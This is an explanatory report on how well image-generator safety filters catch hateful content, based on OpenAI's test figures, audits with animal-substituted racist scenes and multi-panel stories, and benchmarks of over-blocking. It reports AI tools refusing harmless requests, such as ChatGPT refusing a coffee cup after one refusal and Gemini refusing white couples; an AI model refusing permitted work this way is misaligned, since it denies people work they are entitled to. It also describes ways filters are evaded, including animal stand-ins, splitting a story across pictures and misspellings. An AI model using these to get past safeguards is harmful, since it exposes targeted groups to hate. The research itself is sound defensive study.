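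Only a tenth of the sexual prompts ended in a safe picture, so the product depended almost completely on its filters, which did well. Nearly nine in ten of the hate prompts ended in a picture that the grader considered safe, although OpenAI had written the prompts to produce forbidden ones. The model may be good at turning hateful requests into harmless pictures, or the grader may recognise nudity more reliably than hatred, in which case some of the "safe" pictures were hateful. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, so someone would have to look at the pictures.

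The category for violent and non-violent wrongdoing had the highest failure rate. With Sunburst, about 13% of its prompts did not end in a safe picture, and more than a fifth of those got through, compared with less than 1% for sexual content. These figures only approximate recall, because some blocked requests might have led to harmless pictures.

The perfect score for extremism, one of the categories closest to the atrocity pictures described so far, is only slightly reassuring. The percentages fit a set of only 39 prompts, in which Images 2.0's 2.56% would be one picture. If so, even with no failures in 39 attempts, the true failure rate on such prompts could still be as high as about 7%.

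OpenAI itself warns that the automated labels may contain errors, that the number of prompts varies between categories, and that the results apply only to this fixed set of hostile prompts and the versions tested.

The September results also can't be compared with April's. Images 2.0 let through 0.9% in the April card and 1.64% in the September card. The prompts, the grader or the filters may have changed, and OpenAI does not say which. On the same prompts in September, Sunburst let through 1.09%, less than Images 2.0. Comparing that figure with April's 0.9% for Images 2.0 would wrongly suggest that the product had become slightly worse.

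### Comparing companies

OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a system card covering the safety tests and safeguards for Images 2.6, released in November 2026. Given what happened between April and September, a new card's figures show progress only if OpenAI runs the older model on the same prompts.

Comparisons with Google, Microsoft and xAI are even harder because each company has its own rules. A generator with few rules can have high recall, since recall counts only the pictures that the rules forbid. A fair comparison would need to use the same prompts, grader and rules for every product, and none of the companies could have written the rules. For a related reason, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI models in a single safety evaluation. They argue that existing tests are too fragmented to show whether safety is keeping up with ability.

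Outside testers who choose their own prompts have reported much higher failure rates than OpenAI's. In one test that Malwarebytes describes, Grok produced sexualised pictures for 45 of 55 prompts.

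## Why do filters miss pictures that people recognise as hateful?

Filters miss many hateful pictures because no single thing in them is hateful. To see the hatred, a viewer has to connect the parts, recognise what they refer to, and sometimes know who is showing the picture and why. *AnimalFarm* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) tested one version of this problem by replacing the people in racist scenes with cartoon animals. Image generators produced a hateful picture for 88.3% of the requests, and the best of five detectors missed about a quarter of the pictures. These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own tests, which suggest that such failures are very rare.

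### Why hatred is hard to compute

A filter can detect a wound without considering the rest of the picture, but whether a picture is hateful often depends on the combination of things in it. A cartoon of a Jewish man beside a heap of gold coins repeats one old slander, and a cartoon of a Black man with a slice of watermelon repeats another. If the two men swapped props, both cartoons would be unremarkable.

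Suppose a simple filter gives each item in a picture a score, adds up the scores, and blocks the picture if the total is above a threshold *t*. Write *J* and *B* for the scores of the two men, *C* for the coins and *W* for the watermelon. To block both slanders, the filter needs

*J* + *C* > *t* and *B* + *W* > *t*.

To allow the drawings with the props swapped, it needs

*J* + *W* ≤ *t* and *B* + *C* ≤ *t*.

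The conditions for blocking require the four items' scores to total more than 2*t*, while the conditions for allowing require the same total to be at most 2*t*, so no set of scores can meet both. Modern classifiers can learn combinations instead of only adding up parts, but they need examples to learn from. Each group that people insult has its own combinations, and people keep inventing new ones, such as SpongeBob in a cockpit.

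The parts of a hateful message can also be in different pictures. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces two drawings from a 1936 Nazi children's book. In one, a prosperous couple consults a thin Jewish lawyer. In the other, the couple is poor and the lawyer is fat and rich. Each drawing shows a fairly ordinary scene, but a child who saw both would conclude that the lawyer had robbed his clients.

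Some pictures are recognisably hateful only to people who know the history. Nazi propagandists drew Jews as octopuses, so a picture of an octopus with its arms around a globe can be antisemitic, while one of an octopus in an aquarium is not. Present-day politics matters too. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) describes a generated picture of a rally with British flags. The people labelling it disagreed about whether it was hateful. The flag itself is not hateful, so their answers depended on what sort of rally they thought it was.

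The same picture can also teach, mock or glorify, depending on how somebody uses it. Chu and colleagues took 30 racist pictures for their audit from Wikimedia Commons, a public library of images, partly because it documents where they came from. On that site, an old racist cartoon is evidence of what people used to publish. Somebody could also post the same file under a news story about a Black politician to mock him, or print it on a banner for a white supremacist march to celebrate its racism. The pixels are identical in all three cases, so a filter that checks only the picture can't tell them apart.

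People don't fully agree on which pictures are hateful. Giakoumoglou and colleagues had eight people label 1,500 generated pictures and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 for both violence and sexual content, but only 0.61 for hate and 0.62 for stereotypes. All eight labellers had a Greek cultural background, and a more mixed group might have agreed less. Classifiers learn from labels like these, so the disagreement affects what they learn to flag.

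### What moderation tools caught

In a study published in October 2026, Giakoumoglou and colleagues used a language model to turn captions of news photographs into requests for harmful pictures. They gave the requests to five open image models with the external filters switched off, so their rates describe the models alone rather than products.

Requests for gore produced violent pictures 89.2% of the time, and requests for hate produced hateful ones 46.0% of the time. The rate for hate falls to 27.6% if pictures that the labellers considered only mildly hateful are excluded. The original news captions led to hateful pictures about 2% of the time. Two of the five models were community versions marketed as able to draw explicit material, but they were no worse than the others on hate. Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced hateful pictures most often, at 70%.

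The study then ran three moderation tools on the labelled pictures: OpenAI's free classifier, Amazon Rekognition and ShieldGemma, a Google model. OpenAI's tool caught 68.6% of the violent pictures but only 4.3% of the hateful ones. Amazon's caught 63.4% of the violent pictures and 6.8% of the hateful ones. ShieldGemma caught 56.0% of the hateful pictures, but more than three quarters of the pictures it flagged were not hateful.

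These results are partly unfair to the tools. Neither ShieldGemma nor OpenAI's classifier has a category for hateful pictures, so the researchers counted a flag in any category as detecting hate. The collection also included gore and nudity, which the tools flag for other reasons, and the researchers counted those flags as false alarms for hate.

Stereotypes were even harder to detect. All three tools would score a randomly chosen stereotyped picture higher than a randomly chosen one without stereotypes only 46% to 49% of the time, which is about the same as chance. A company can't fix this by choosing a stricter threshold, because the scores contain almost no information about stereotypes.

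No one in these cases was trying to evade the tools' safety mechanisms. Other studies have found that people who do try often succeed.

### Racist scenes with animals in them

Cartoonists have long used animals to insult groups of people. Chu and colleagues describe recent AI-generated examples from TikTok in which monkeys and gorillas stood for Black people. One, a gorilla in a pink wig that mocked Black women, had 3.9 million views before it was removed.

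For their audit, published in November 2026, Chu and colleagues collected 792 images posted on 4chan's politics board in early March. They kept only the 35 that two reviewers independently agreed showed a hateful scene and did not depend mainly on text. They then wrote a description of each scene in both English and Chinese, replacing the people with cats, rabbits, foxes, pigs or Labubu, a toothy collectible toy. The racism remained in details such as the clothes, props and setting.

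The researchers used the 30 pictures from Wikimedia Commons in two more tests. In one, they asked the generator to replace the people in each picture with animals. In the other, they asked for the same change and then, in the same conversation, for different poses.

The researchers ran the text test on eight generators. Seven generators could edit pictures, and three could hold a conversation. The researchers made every request three times, for a total of 14,250 queries. That total includes second requests in conversations that they never sent because the first request failed. Five people labelled the results. At least two judged each picture, and a third settled disagreements.

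The generators returned 13,124 pictures, of which 12,584 were hateful. That is 95.9% of the pictures and 88.3% of the queries. The table uses the share of queries. Some companies have a separate version of the model for editing.

| Generator | Text prompts | Edits | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image (Alibaba) | 99.3% | 87.6% | – |
| Z-Image-Turbo (Alibaba) | 97.8% | – | – |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 (Tencent) | 98.7% | 88.0% | – |
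| Seedream 5.0 (ByteDance) | 98.7% | 87.3% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 98.6% | 79.8% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash (Google) | 97.2% | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| FLUX.2 (Black Forest Labs) | 94.0% | 80.0% | – |
| GPT Image 2 (OpenAI) | 66.6% | 68.0% | 75.3% |

GPT Image 2, the model behind OpenAI's Images 2.0, had the lowest rate of hateful pictures in every test, but only because it returned fewer pictures. Every picture it drew from a text prompt was hateful. It returned nothing for about a third of the text prompts, probably mostly because it refused them, though that count also includes technical failures. It drew a picture for 77.3% of the Chinese prompts and 55.8% of the English ones, so OpenAI's safeguards may work better in English.

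The audit's 14,250 queries all come from only 65 scenes, and just one of the 30 pictures used for editing and conversations targeted Muslims. The results are therefore precise for these scenes but could be quite different for others. The audit also didn't include the same scenes with human characters, so it can't show whether using animals made the generators more willing to draw them.

The labellers had an advantage over ordinary viewers, because they had seen the version with people and knew what to look for. They were supposed to call a picture hateful only if the picture itself contained a recognisable sign of hatred. Pairs of labellers agreed on 96.0% of the pictures, but nearly all the pictures were hateful, so labels assigned at random in the same proportions would have matched about 91% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for this chance agreement, was 0.562, where 1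 is perfect agreement. The labellers mostly disagreed over ambiguous details such as colours and clothing, and rarely over a noose or a slave market.

### Five detectors with the same blind spot

Chu and colleagues then selected 4,370 of the hateful animal pictures and ran five detectors on them. Three were general AI models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers gave a definition of hateful content. The other two were LlavaGuard, a model trained for safety checks, and Q16, a simpler classifier built on CLIP. The table shows how the detectors did on these pictures, on the 30 original pictures of people, and on the edited versions of those originals.

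| Detector | Originals with people | Edited to show animals | All animal pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 76.6% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 97% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| Q16 | 80% | 65.8% | 57.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 48.3% | 42.5% |
| LlavaGuard | 70% | 37.5% | 28.0% |

Every detector did worse on the edited versions than on the originals, and LlavaGuard's recall fell by almost half. However, there were only 30 originals, and the paper warns against comparing recall between different sets of pictures. OpenAI's free classifier and Amazon's tool caught none of the originals, so the researchers left them out of the larger test.

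All five detectors missed 10.4% of the animal pictures. If their errors had been unrelated, you would expect them all to miss

0.261 × 0.323 × 0.430 × 0.575 × 0.720 ≈ 1.5%.

The real figure is about seven times higher, so these detectors tend to miss the same pictures, even though different organisations built them.

The weaker detectors were also worse at catching hateful pictures of some animals than others. Q16 caught 66.0% of those with pigs but only 40.0% of those with cats. Labubu, which has a more human body, was the easiest character for four of the five detectors to catch. Perhaps the detectors associate cats with harmless content because cats appear in so many harmless pictures, but the audit did not test this.

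### What the detectors were looking at

To find out what went wrong, Chu and colleagues compared pairs of pictures that showed the same scene, once with a person and once with an animal. In one pair, an anti-Asian caricature, Q16 gave the version with a person a hate score of 0.734 and the version with a cat 0.342. A map of the areas that affected the score showed that Q16 responded to the area around the person's mouth and chin. It responded less to the cat's face, although the exaggerated features were still there.

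Researchers tested LlavaGuard by covering one small square of the picture at a time and measuring how the hate score changed. Covering the face of a racist caricature lowered the score, so the face had counted as evidence of hate. In the version that showed a cat instead of a person, covering the face made little difference or even raised the score. LlavaGuard's probability of hate was 0.881 for the person and 0.377 for the cat.

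The necessary information does seem to reach these systems. CLIP, which Q16 uses to read pictures, responded to the word "watermelon" in the right part of a racist cat picture. But it responded to "thick lips" and "cute animal" in neighbouring parts of the cat's face. A classifier working from CLIP's output may therefore have trouble telling an insulting feature from an appealing one.

Chu and colleagues conclude that the detectors may rely too much on cues from human faces and bodies. They chose pairs that the detector had got wrong, so this explains some errors but may not explain most of them.

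### Turning the animals back into people

The researchers first tried better instructions, telling the detectors to imagine people in place of the animals and reason step by step. On a test set of 3,495 hateful and 3,650 harmless pictures, this raised Gemini's recall from 66.9% to 81.4% but GPT-5.5's only from 76.1% to 79.3%.

Two other remedies worked much better. One, called depiction reversal, needs no training and uses Gemini 3.1 Flash three times. The model first describes the picture without dwelling on the characters' species. It then rewrites the description with people in it. Finally, it judges whether the rewritten scene is hateful. Recall rose to 92.7%, compared with 69.2% without the rewriting step, so most of the improvement came from replacing the animals with people.

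The other remedy was a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, trained on 1,338 pictures to go through the same reasoning in one step. It caught 97.2% of the hateful pictures. It also caught 96.6% of the hateful Labubu pictures, although its training set contained no Labubu.

The paper scores both remedies with a measure called F₁, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

A perfect detector scores 1. Depiction reversal scored 0.962 and the trained model 0.979, compared with 0.864 for GPT-5.5, the best of the original detectors. However, the trained model's precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 50 of the 3,650 harmless pictures, compared with 3 for depiction reversal.

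The harmless pictures were easy to classify, though, because most of them showed animals in pleasant or neutral everyday scenes, and the set included no satire or teaching material. A better test would include pages from Art Spiegelman's *Maus*, a comic that draws Jews as mice and Germans as cats to tell the story of a Holocaust survivor.

Depiction reversal may also fail on the kind of picture that motivated the audit. The audit's cats and rabbits were stand-ins, and the insult lay in the rest of the scene. But when somebody draws a Black woman as a gorilla, the gorilla itself is the insult, so a model that rewrites the scene with a woman in a pink wig removes the racism before judging the scene. The audit included no apes or rats, so nobody knows how often this would happen.

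### When the hatred is spread over several pictures

A filter that checks one picture at a time is unlikely to catch something like the Nazi children's book. Leng and colleagues turned 55 hateful stories from 4chan into short series of ordinary-looking scenes and requested them from five generators made by Google and OpenAI. GPT Image 2 failed to finish 6.2% of the series, and human labellers judged 99.0% of the finished ones hateful, so about 93% of its attempts produced a hateful story.

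The older GPT Image 1.5 was no better in English, where 99.0% of its finished stories were hateful. In Chinese the figure was only 66.1%, because some of the stories depended on words in a sign or speech bubble and the model wrote gibberish instead of Chinese. It produced fewer hateful stories because it was less capable, not because it was safer, as with the rivals that couldn't follow Bellingcat's prompts in 2023.

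Leng and colleagues gave detectors whole stories to judge. The best general model caught 67.5% of the hateful ones, and no dedicated safety tool caught more than 34.9%. The researchers then tried checking the user's requests. A model that reread the conversation each time the user asked for another picture stopped 97.3% of the hateful stories before they were complete, and wrongly stopped 2 of 110 harmless ones. Their best method for judging only the finished pictures caught 80.2%. A story's purpose is apparently easier to detect from the requests than from the pictures, at least when the user makes all the requests in the same conversation.

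Detectors can catch more from the pictures alone by looking for hidden connections between them, but they sometimes find connections that aren't there and flag harmless pictures. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (Lv, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on sets of pictures that are harmful only in combination, such as scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down. OpenAI's free classifier caught 16% of the harmful sets. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 94% but also flagged about a third of the harmless sets. GPT-5.4 caught 76% and flagged 6% of the harmless sets.

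### Why OpenAI's figure is so much lower

In its September 2026 test, OpenAI reported that Images 2.0 let through a forbidden picture for 0.36% of its hate prompts, which fits one failure in about 277 prompts. Chu and colleagues got a hateful picture for 66.6% of their text prompts, a rate 185 times as high. Chance can't explain the gap, because one failure in 277 prompts would be unlikely if the true rate were above about 2%.

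| Outcome | OpenAI's hate prompts | Chu and colleagues' text prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No picture | 16.9% | 33.4% |
| Picture judged acceptable | 82.7% | 0% |
| Picture judged hateful | 0.36% | 66.6% |

Weaker blocking doesn't explain the difference either, because users would have received fewer pictures in the audit than in OpenAI's test. The difference lies in the pictures that came out. OpenAI's grader accepted all but one of about 230, while the audit's labellers rejected all 699.

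The prompts are probably the main reason. OpenAI wrote its prompts to produce forbidden pictures, but it has not published them. If many of them ask openly for hatred, the model can detect this and draw something milder. Chu and colleagues described scenes in enough detail that a generator could reproduce the hatred just by following instructions. They chose the scenes without regard to whether existing generators would draw them, so they weren't just collecting known failures. Half of their prompts were in Chinese, but GPT Image 2's rate for the English half was still 55.8%.

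The definitions of hate differ too. Chu and colleagues took theirs from Anthropic's guidance on content moderation, while OpenAI judged pictures by its own policy. That policy might allow some of the animal pictures, especially since OpenAI now puts more weight on the risk of real harm. A change of definition can have a large effect. In the October study, the rate for hate fell from 46.0% to 27.6% when mild cases no longer counted, though this is far smaller than a factor of 185.

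OpenAI used software to judge its pictures, whereas the audit used people, and this difference could matter more than a simple correction suggests. If OpenAI's grader missed about a quarter of hateful pictures, as GPT-5.5 did in the audit, correcting for that would raise 0.36% only to about 0.5%. But this correction assumes that the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the filters' mistakes. The filters have already removed the hateful pictures that they recognise, so a grader with the same blind spot would accept most of the rest. The five detectors in the audit shared a blind spot, so OpenAI's grader and filters may well share one too. Taking the consensus of ten judgements, as OpenAI did in April, doesn't correct a mistake that the grader makes every time.

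The audit's labellers could also have marked too many pictures as hateful, because they knew the original scenes. Someone who didn't know the scenes might have seen only a cat in odd clothes in some of the pictures.

Finally, the two tests may not have gone through the same safeguards. Chu and colleagues used the API with its default settings, not the looser "low" filter that OpenAI also offers. OpenAI says it tested the whole safety system, including a check before the request reaches the image generator. In ChatGPT, a chat model can also decline or soften a request. But the developer in *API Issue* found the API stricter than ChatGPT, so the API may not always be the easier route.

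The 93% reported by Leng and colleagues makes it harder to dismiss the audit's result as a fluke. But several researchers worked on both papers, and both papers used 4chan material and OpenAI's API, so a separate team should repeat the test.

Outsiders can't tell how OpenAI's grader would have labelled the animal pictures, or whether people would have accepted the 230 pictures that came out of OpenAI's test. OpenAI could answer both questions by publishing its hate prompts and pictures, or by having people label a sample. Anyone with an account could try the audit's scenes in ChatGPT, but they would now be testing a newer product, Images 2.6, which OpenAI released in November 2026. Neither Chu and colleagues nor Leng and colleagues tested that version.

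## What do filters block by mistake?

Filters have blocked requests for a placenta, a cat in a cowboy hat, a white couple and a coffee cup. Most of these mistakes happen because a harmless request shares a word or a subject with forbidden ones. In one 2026 test on everyday photographs, products from OpenAI blocked about 1% of harmless edits and products from Google about 4%. Both blocked more when a harmless picture touched on a sensitive theme. Because nearly all requests are legitimate, a filter that wrongly blocks only 1% of them can still block more innocent requests than forbidden ones.

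### Medical words on Midjourney

In early 2023, Midjourney refused any prompt containing "placenta", "fallopian tubes", "cervix" or several other words for the reproductive system, but accepted "liver" and "kidney". PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn* (2023), which summarised a report by MIT Technology Review, described the ban as a temporary measure against shocking and gory pictures. Julia Rockwell, a clinical data analyst, ran into it when she tried to make a fun picture of a placenta for a friend who studies them.

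*AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* (The Intercept, 2023) reports that Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL·E 2 both rejected requests for abortion pills in the style of Matisse. Midjourney generated images of antique stethoscopes but blocked the words "speculum", "condom" and "IUD".

The ban also failed to stop the pictures it was meant to block. A variant spelling of one banned medical term got through and produced images of nudity and injuries, including a screaming woman with a slashed throat. Bill Howe, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told The Intercept that locking down prompts produces "tons of false positives and tons of false negatives". He thought companies did it because it was cheaper than fixing the training data. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, said he was testing a smarter system that would not rely on banned words.

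### Bing after the 9/11 cartoons

When Microsoft tightened Bing's filters in October 2023, people complained that the tool had become useless for ordinary pictures. Bing reportedly locked one user out for requesting "a cat with a cowboy hat and boots". Another user asked for people dancing on a cake and got a woman in a ballerina dress standing next to one. When the user described that picture in the next prompt, Bing blocked the prompt. According to PetaPixel, Jez Corden of Windows Central, a site about Microsoft products, said he could make cartoon zombie art one week but not the next. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Bing Image Creator Users Receive Content Warning For Harmless Prompts* adds a request for a man breaking a server rack with a sledgehammer, where the reason for the block is easier to guess.

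The filter even blocked random pictures generated by Bing's "surprise me" button. TechRadar's *Microsoft reins in Bing AI’s Image Creator* describes the tool making such a picture and then immediately censoring it. Windows Central reproduced this and found that it was not rare.

Some of these blocks may have been correct. Image generators sometimes add gore or nudity that nobody requested, and output checks are meant to stop such pictures. The user sees only a warning, so they can't tell whether the filter blocked a harmless picture.

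Bing was already blocking harmless prompts before the scandal. 404 Media found in September that Bing refused "Marcus Aurelius riding a unicorn" but accepted prompts for Caligula, Nero and Commodus, who were much more violent emperors. Users had also reported that it blocked "American flag" and pictures of geese.

Microsoft acknowledged in a Bing notice that the system could block safe content by mistake, and on 11 October the executive Mikhail Parakhin said the company was improving the moderation system, according to Windows Central's *Bing Image Creator's biggest flaw may soon be fixed by Microsoft*. More than a year later, Windows Latest (2024) still found restrictions on phrases such as "short black hair", apparently because the software could connect them with race. None of these reports measures how often filters block safe content by mistake, and people whose harmless prompts worked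 had no reason to post about it.

### Google's Gemini in February 2024

Google's Gemini app began generating pictures of people at the start of February 2024, using a model called Imagen 2. Within three weeks, users were posting pictures of a Black woman as a US founding father, an Indian woman as pope, and Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers. For *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, Robertson asked for a US senator from the 1800s and got what appeared to be Black and Native American women. The first woman in the Senate served in 1922 and was white. Robertson pointed out that such pictures erase a real history of discrimination.

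Gemini also refused ordinary requests. According to The New York Times, it drew Chinese and Black couples but not white ones, and the reason given was to avoid "harmful stereotypes and biases". One user's request for a German soldier in 1943 failed until he misspelled "soldier", which suggests that part of the filter matched text. Robertson could not get the soldiers on a desktop computer, but a colleague got them from the mobile app. When AP tested Gemini on 23 February, it refused to draw the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests or Tiananmen Square, and one reply mentioned the "trivialization of sensitive topics".

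Nobody outside Google knows how common either problem was. Many of the examples came from right-wing accounts that wanted to embarrass the company, so they had reason to post the worst results. A reporter for The Washington Post (2024) asked for pictures of an engineer, a teacher, a handsome man and several others, and got white people.

Google said on 21 February that it was "missing the mark", and the next day it stopped Gemini from drawing people. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. The tuning failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Separately, the model had become much more cautious than Google intended, "wrongly interpreting some very anodyne prompts as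 sensitive".

Raghavan, a senior vice president, did not say how the tuning worked. Margaret Mitchell, who used to help lead Google's AI ethics team, told The Washington Post that Google could have been adding words to prompts, so that "portrait of a chef" became "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". Or it could have generated more pictures than it needed and moved those with darker-skinned people to the front. OpenAI had changed an earlier version of DALL·E with the same aim in 2022. Either method would work well for chefs but would misrepresent the German army of 1943 unless the system also checked whether the prompt had a historical setting.

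Only Gemini's refusals were therefore strictly a filter's mistake, since it did draw the soldiers. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the responses "completely unacceptable" and promised better testing and launch procedures in a memo published in *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (Albergotti, 2024). Albergotti thought Google had made technical errors in its guardrails and that nobody there had set out to draw a female pope. This seems likely, since a company trying to push an agenda would probably not have chosen to do it with pictures of Nazis. In a test by Fox Business' *Racial bias in artificial intelligence*, Meta's chatbot also refused to show a white person but drew people of other races, while ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot drew people of all the races requested.

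The pause blocked far more than the original filters had. For about six months, users could not generate pictures of people, even for harmless requests such as a man walking a dog. In August 2024, Google's *New in Gemini* announced that pictures of people would return, first for paying customers using English. Google still did not support any "depictions of minors", which ruled out an illustration of a primary school class.

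### Tests of over-blocking

Researchers have started building tests to measure how often filters make these mistakes, which anecdotes can't show. For *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to write 4,600 prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as one for a tutorial on blowing up buildings with fireworks in the video game *Minecraft*. They then made harmful versions of some of them. The table shows the share of harmless and harmful prompts that each of five products refused.

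| Product | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% | 24.6 points |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 18.7 points |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 19.5 points |
| DALL·E 3 through the API | 18.5% | 57.2% | 38.7 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 1.0 point |

These percentages are a poor guide to everyday use, because Cheng and colleagues kept prompts that another model tended to refuse and ran FLUX at its strictest setting. The products are also old by now. The test is a good measure of whether a filter can tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

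Products that were safer on the harmful prompts generally refused more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898 (1 would be a perfect match). But DALL·E 3's API refused more harmful prompts than Imagen 3 and fewer harmless ones, so some filters are better on both counts. In ChatGPT, the same model refused 19 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than it did through the API, but also 33 points more of the harmless ones. Cheng and colleagues guess that OpenAI had set stricter policies for the general public.

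In the illegal activities category, ChatGPT and FLUX refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. A prompt for a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes was refused, while one for a realistic scene of smugglers doing the same thing was accepted. When an AI model reworded the harmless prompts in this category, ChatGPT's refusal rate fell from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning.

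A test that uses only harmful prompts doesn't measure mistaken blocking, and a product can score well on it by refusing. In *UniSAFE* (2026), for example, GPT-5 gave fewer harmful results than Gemini 2.5, but most of GPT-5's harmless results were refusals.

Filters can also make mistakes when people edit pictures, because they have to judge the picture as well as the request. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, paired 660 pictures with nine instructions. Some instructions were neutral, such as improving the brightness, some asked to blur or soften anything sensitive, and some asked to make the picture worse. Half of the pictures were safe, but even those came from collections about themes such as violence and hate. They repeated the test on 200 everyday photographs.

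| Harmless request | Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked | OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any harmless edit to an everyday photograph | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Any harmless edit to a safe picture on a risky theme | 10.9% | 7.0% |
| Softening an unsafe picture | 20.2% | 20.5% |

(The last two rows are calculated from the paper's figures, which the paper combines into overall rates of 14.0% and 11.5%.)

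The oddest result is in the last row, where both products blocked one in five requests to make a picture less harmful. A picture editor might make such a request to blur an injured person's face before publication. The products blocked neutral edits to unsafe pictures only slightly more often, at 24.2% and 22.4%, so asking for a less harmful picture made little difference. The OpenAI product tested was a small, older one, and newer products may do better.

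*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied stereotypes using neutral prompts, such as one for a person sprinting on a track. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of the requests, mostly those about race, religion and profession, while GPT Image 2 failed on 0.3%. The prompts came from a collection of known stereotypes, so they are unusual, and some failures may have been technical. Nano Banana 2 also appears to be one of the models that drew nearly every racist animal scene Chu and colleagues described to them, so blocking neutral prompts about race evidently did not make it good at recognising racism.

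### One refusal that led to others

A filter can also block harmless requests because of an earlier one. For *The Violation State* (2026), DeVilling began 30 conversations with ChatGPT in November 2025 by uploading an estate agent's watermarked photograph and asking it to remove the writing. ChatGPT refused, and then refused to draw a new version of the room, although it had sometimes offered to. DeVilling next asked for pictures of a kitchen, a bedroom, an abstract pattern and a coffee cup. ChatGPT refused 116 of these 120 requests. In ten conversations that didn't start with the photograph, it drew all 40 pictures requested.

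ChatGPT still wrote computer code in the affected conversations, so the block applied only to pictures. Waiting up to nine minutes did not lift it. One person ran this small study by hand on a single day with one kind of trigger, but the gap is too large to be luck.

Considering earlier requests can help filters, since rereading the conversation caught more of Leng and colleagues' hateful stories than checking only the pictures. As far as the published results indicate, none of the harmless stories in that test began with a refused request, so the test did not cover what happened to DeVilling.

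### An invented example with 4 billion requests

Suppose a company receives 4 billion picture requests a week, and one in 1,000 breaks its rules. Its filters catch 96% of what they should block, the same recall OpenAI's had in April 2026, and wrongly block 1% of legitimate requests. The 4 billion matches OpenAI's published figure for pictures, but the one in 1,000 and the 1% are made up.

Missed: 4 billion × 0.001 × 0.04 = 160,000

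Wrongly blocked: 4 billion × 0.999 × 0.01 ≈ 40 million

The filters also correctly stop 3.84 million requests, so only about 9% of the requests they stop break the rules. Both error rates look small, but the share is this low because legitimate requests outnumber bad ones 999 to 1, and the filters wrongly block 1% of the legitimate ones.

The company can change the balance by moving the filter's threshold. To see the effect, suppose that the filter's scores for legitimate and rule-breaking requests each form a bell curve of the same width. For 96% recall and 1% wrongly blocked, the two curves' centres have to be about 4.08 standard deviations apart. Keeping the curves fixed and moving only the threshold gives these weekly results:

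| Recall | Legitimate requests blocked | Bad requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked (number) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.06% | 800,000 | 2.4 million |
| 90% | 0.26% | 400,000 | 10 million |
| 96% | 1% | 160,000 | 40 million |
| 99% | 4% | 40,000 | 160 million |

The tradeoff gets worse as recall rises. Going from 80% to 90% recall blocks about 20 more legitimate requests for each extra bad one caught. Going from 90% to 96% blocks over 120, and going from 96% to 99% blocks about 1,000. Real scores won't follow bell curves exactly, but the pattern probably holds because the last few bad requests are usually the ones that look most like legitimate ones. A better filter moves the curves further apart, which can reduce both missed bad requests and blocked legitimate ones.

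### Who bears the cost

Wrongly blocked requests cluster around certain subjects, so even a 1% overall error rate can be more than a minor nuisance for people who work on those subjects. A history teacher preparing a lesson on Tiananmen Square needs words that trigger filters, and artists who work with horror or crime have the same trouble. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (October 2026), a test of AI tools for designing interactive stories, reported that GPT Image 2 had refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital.

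Filters can also harm the groups they are supposed to protect. When a company treats a group's name as a warning sign, members of that group find it harder to make pictures of themselves. Word bans can also block material about women's health. Renee Bracey Sherman, who runs a nonprofit for people who have had abortions, worried that such bans would cut off poor people and women of colour from information they need. These blocks can last for years. After Google Photos labelled two Black people as gorillas in 2015, Google stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla, monkey or ape, and The New York Times reported in 2024 that the policy was still in place.

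There is a decent case for accepting some mistaken refusals, because someone who is refused a picture can usually reword the request, use another tool or find a real photograph, while someone who appears in a fake nude can't get it back once it has spread. If one missed picture does more damage than 1,000 refusals, then even the step in the table that adds the most mistaken refusals for each extra picture caught is worth taking. That much damage is plausible for child abuse images and much less so for cartoon zombies, which is a reason to set a different threshold for each category. OpenAI made a related judgement in 2025, when it loosened its rules for pictures that were merely offensive.

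The argument for extra refusals holds only if they prevent harm. Midjourney still produced gore despite its ban on medical words, and ChatGPT protected no one by refusing the coffee cup request.

Gemini's refusal to draw Tiananmen Square is partly defensible, because genuine photographs of the protests exist and a realistic fake could mislead people in the same way as the false portraits from Auschwitz. But a teacher may only want a labelled drawing of the square, and a filter could allow that while refusing fake photographs.

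## Does protecting a company's reputation protect other people?

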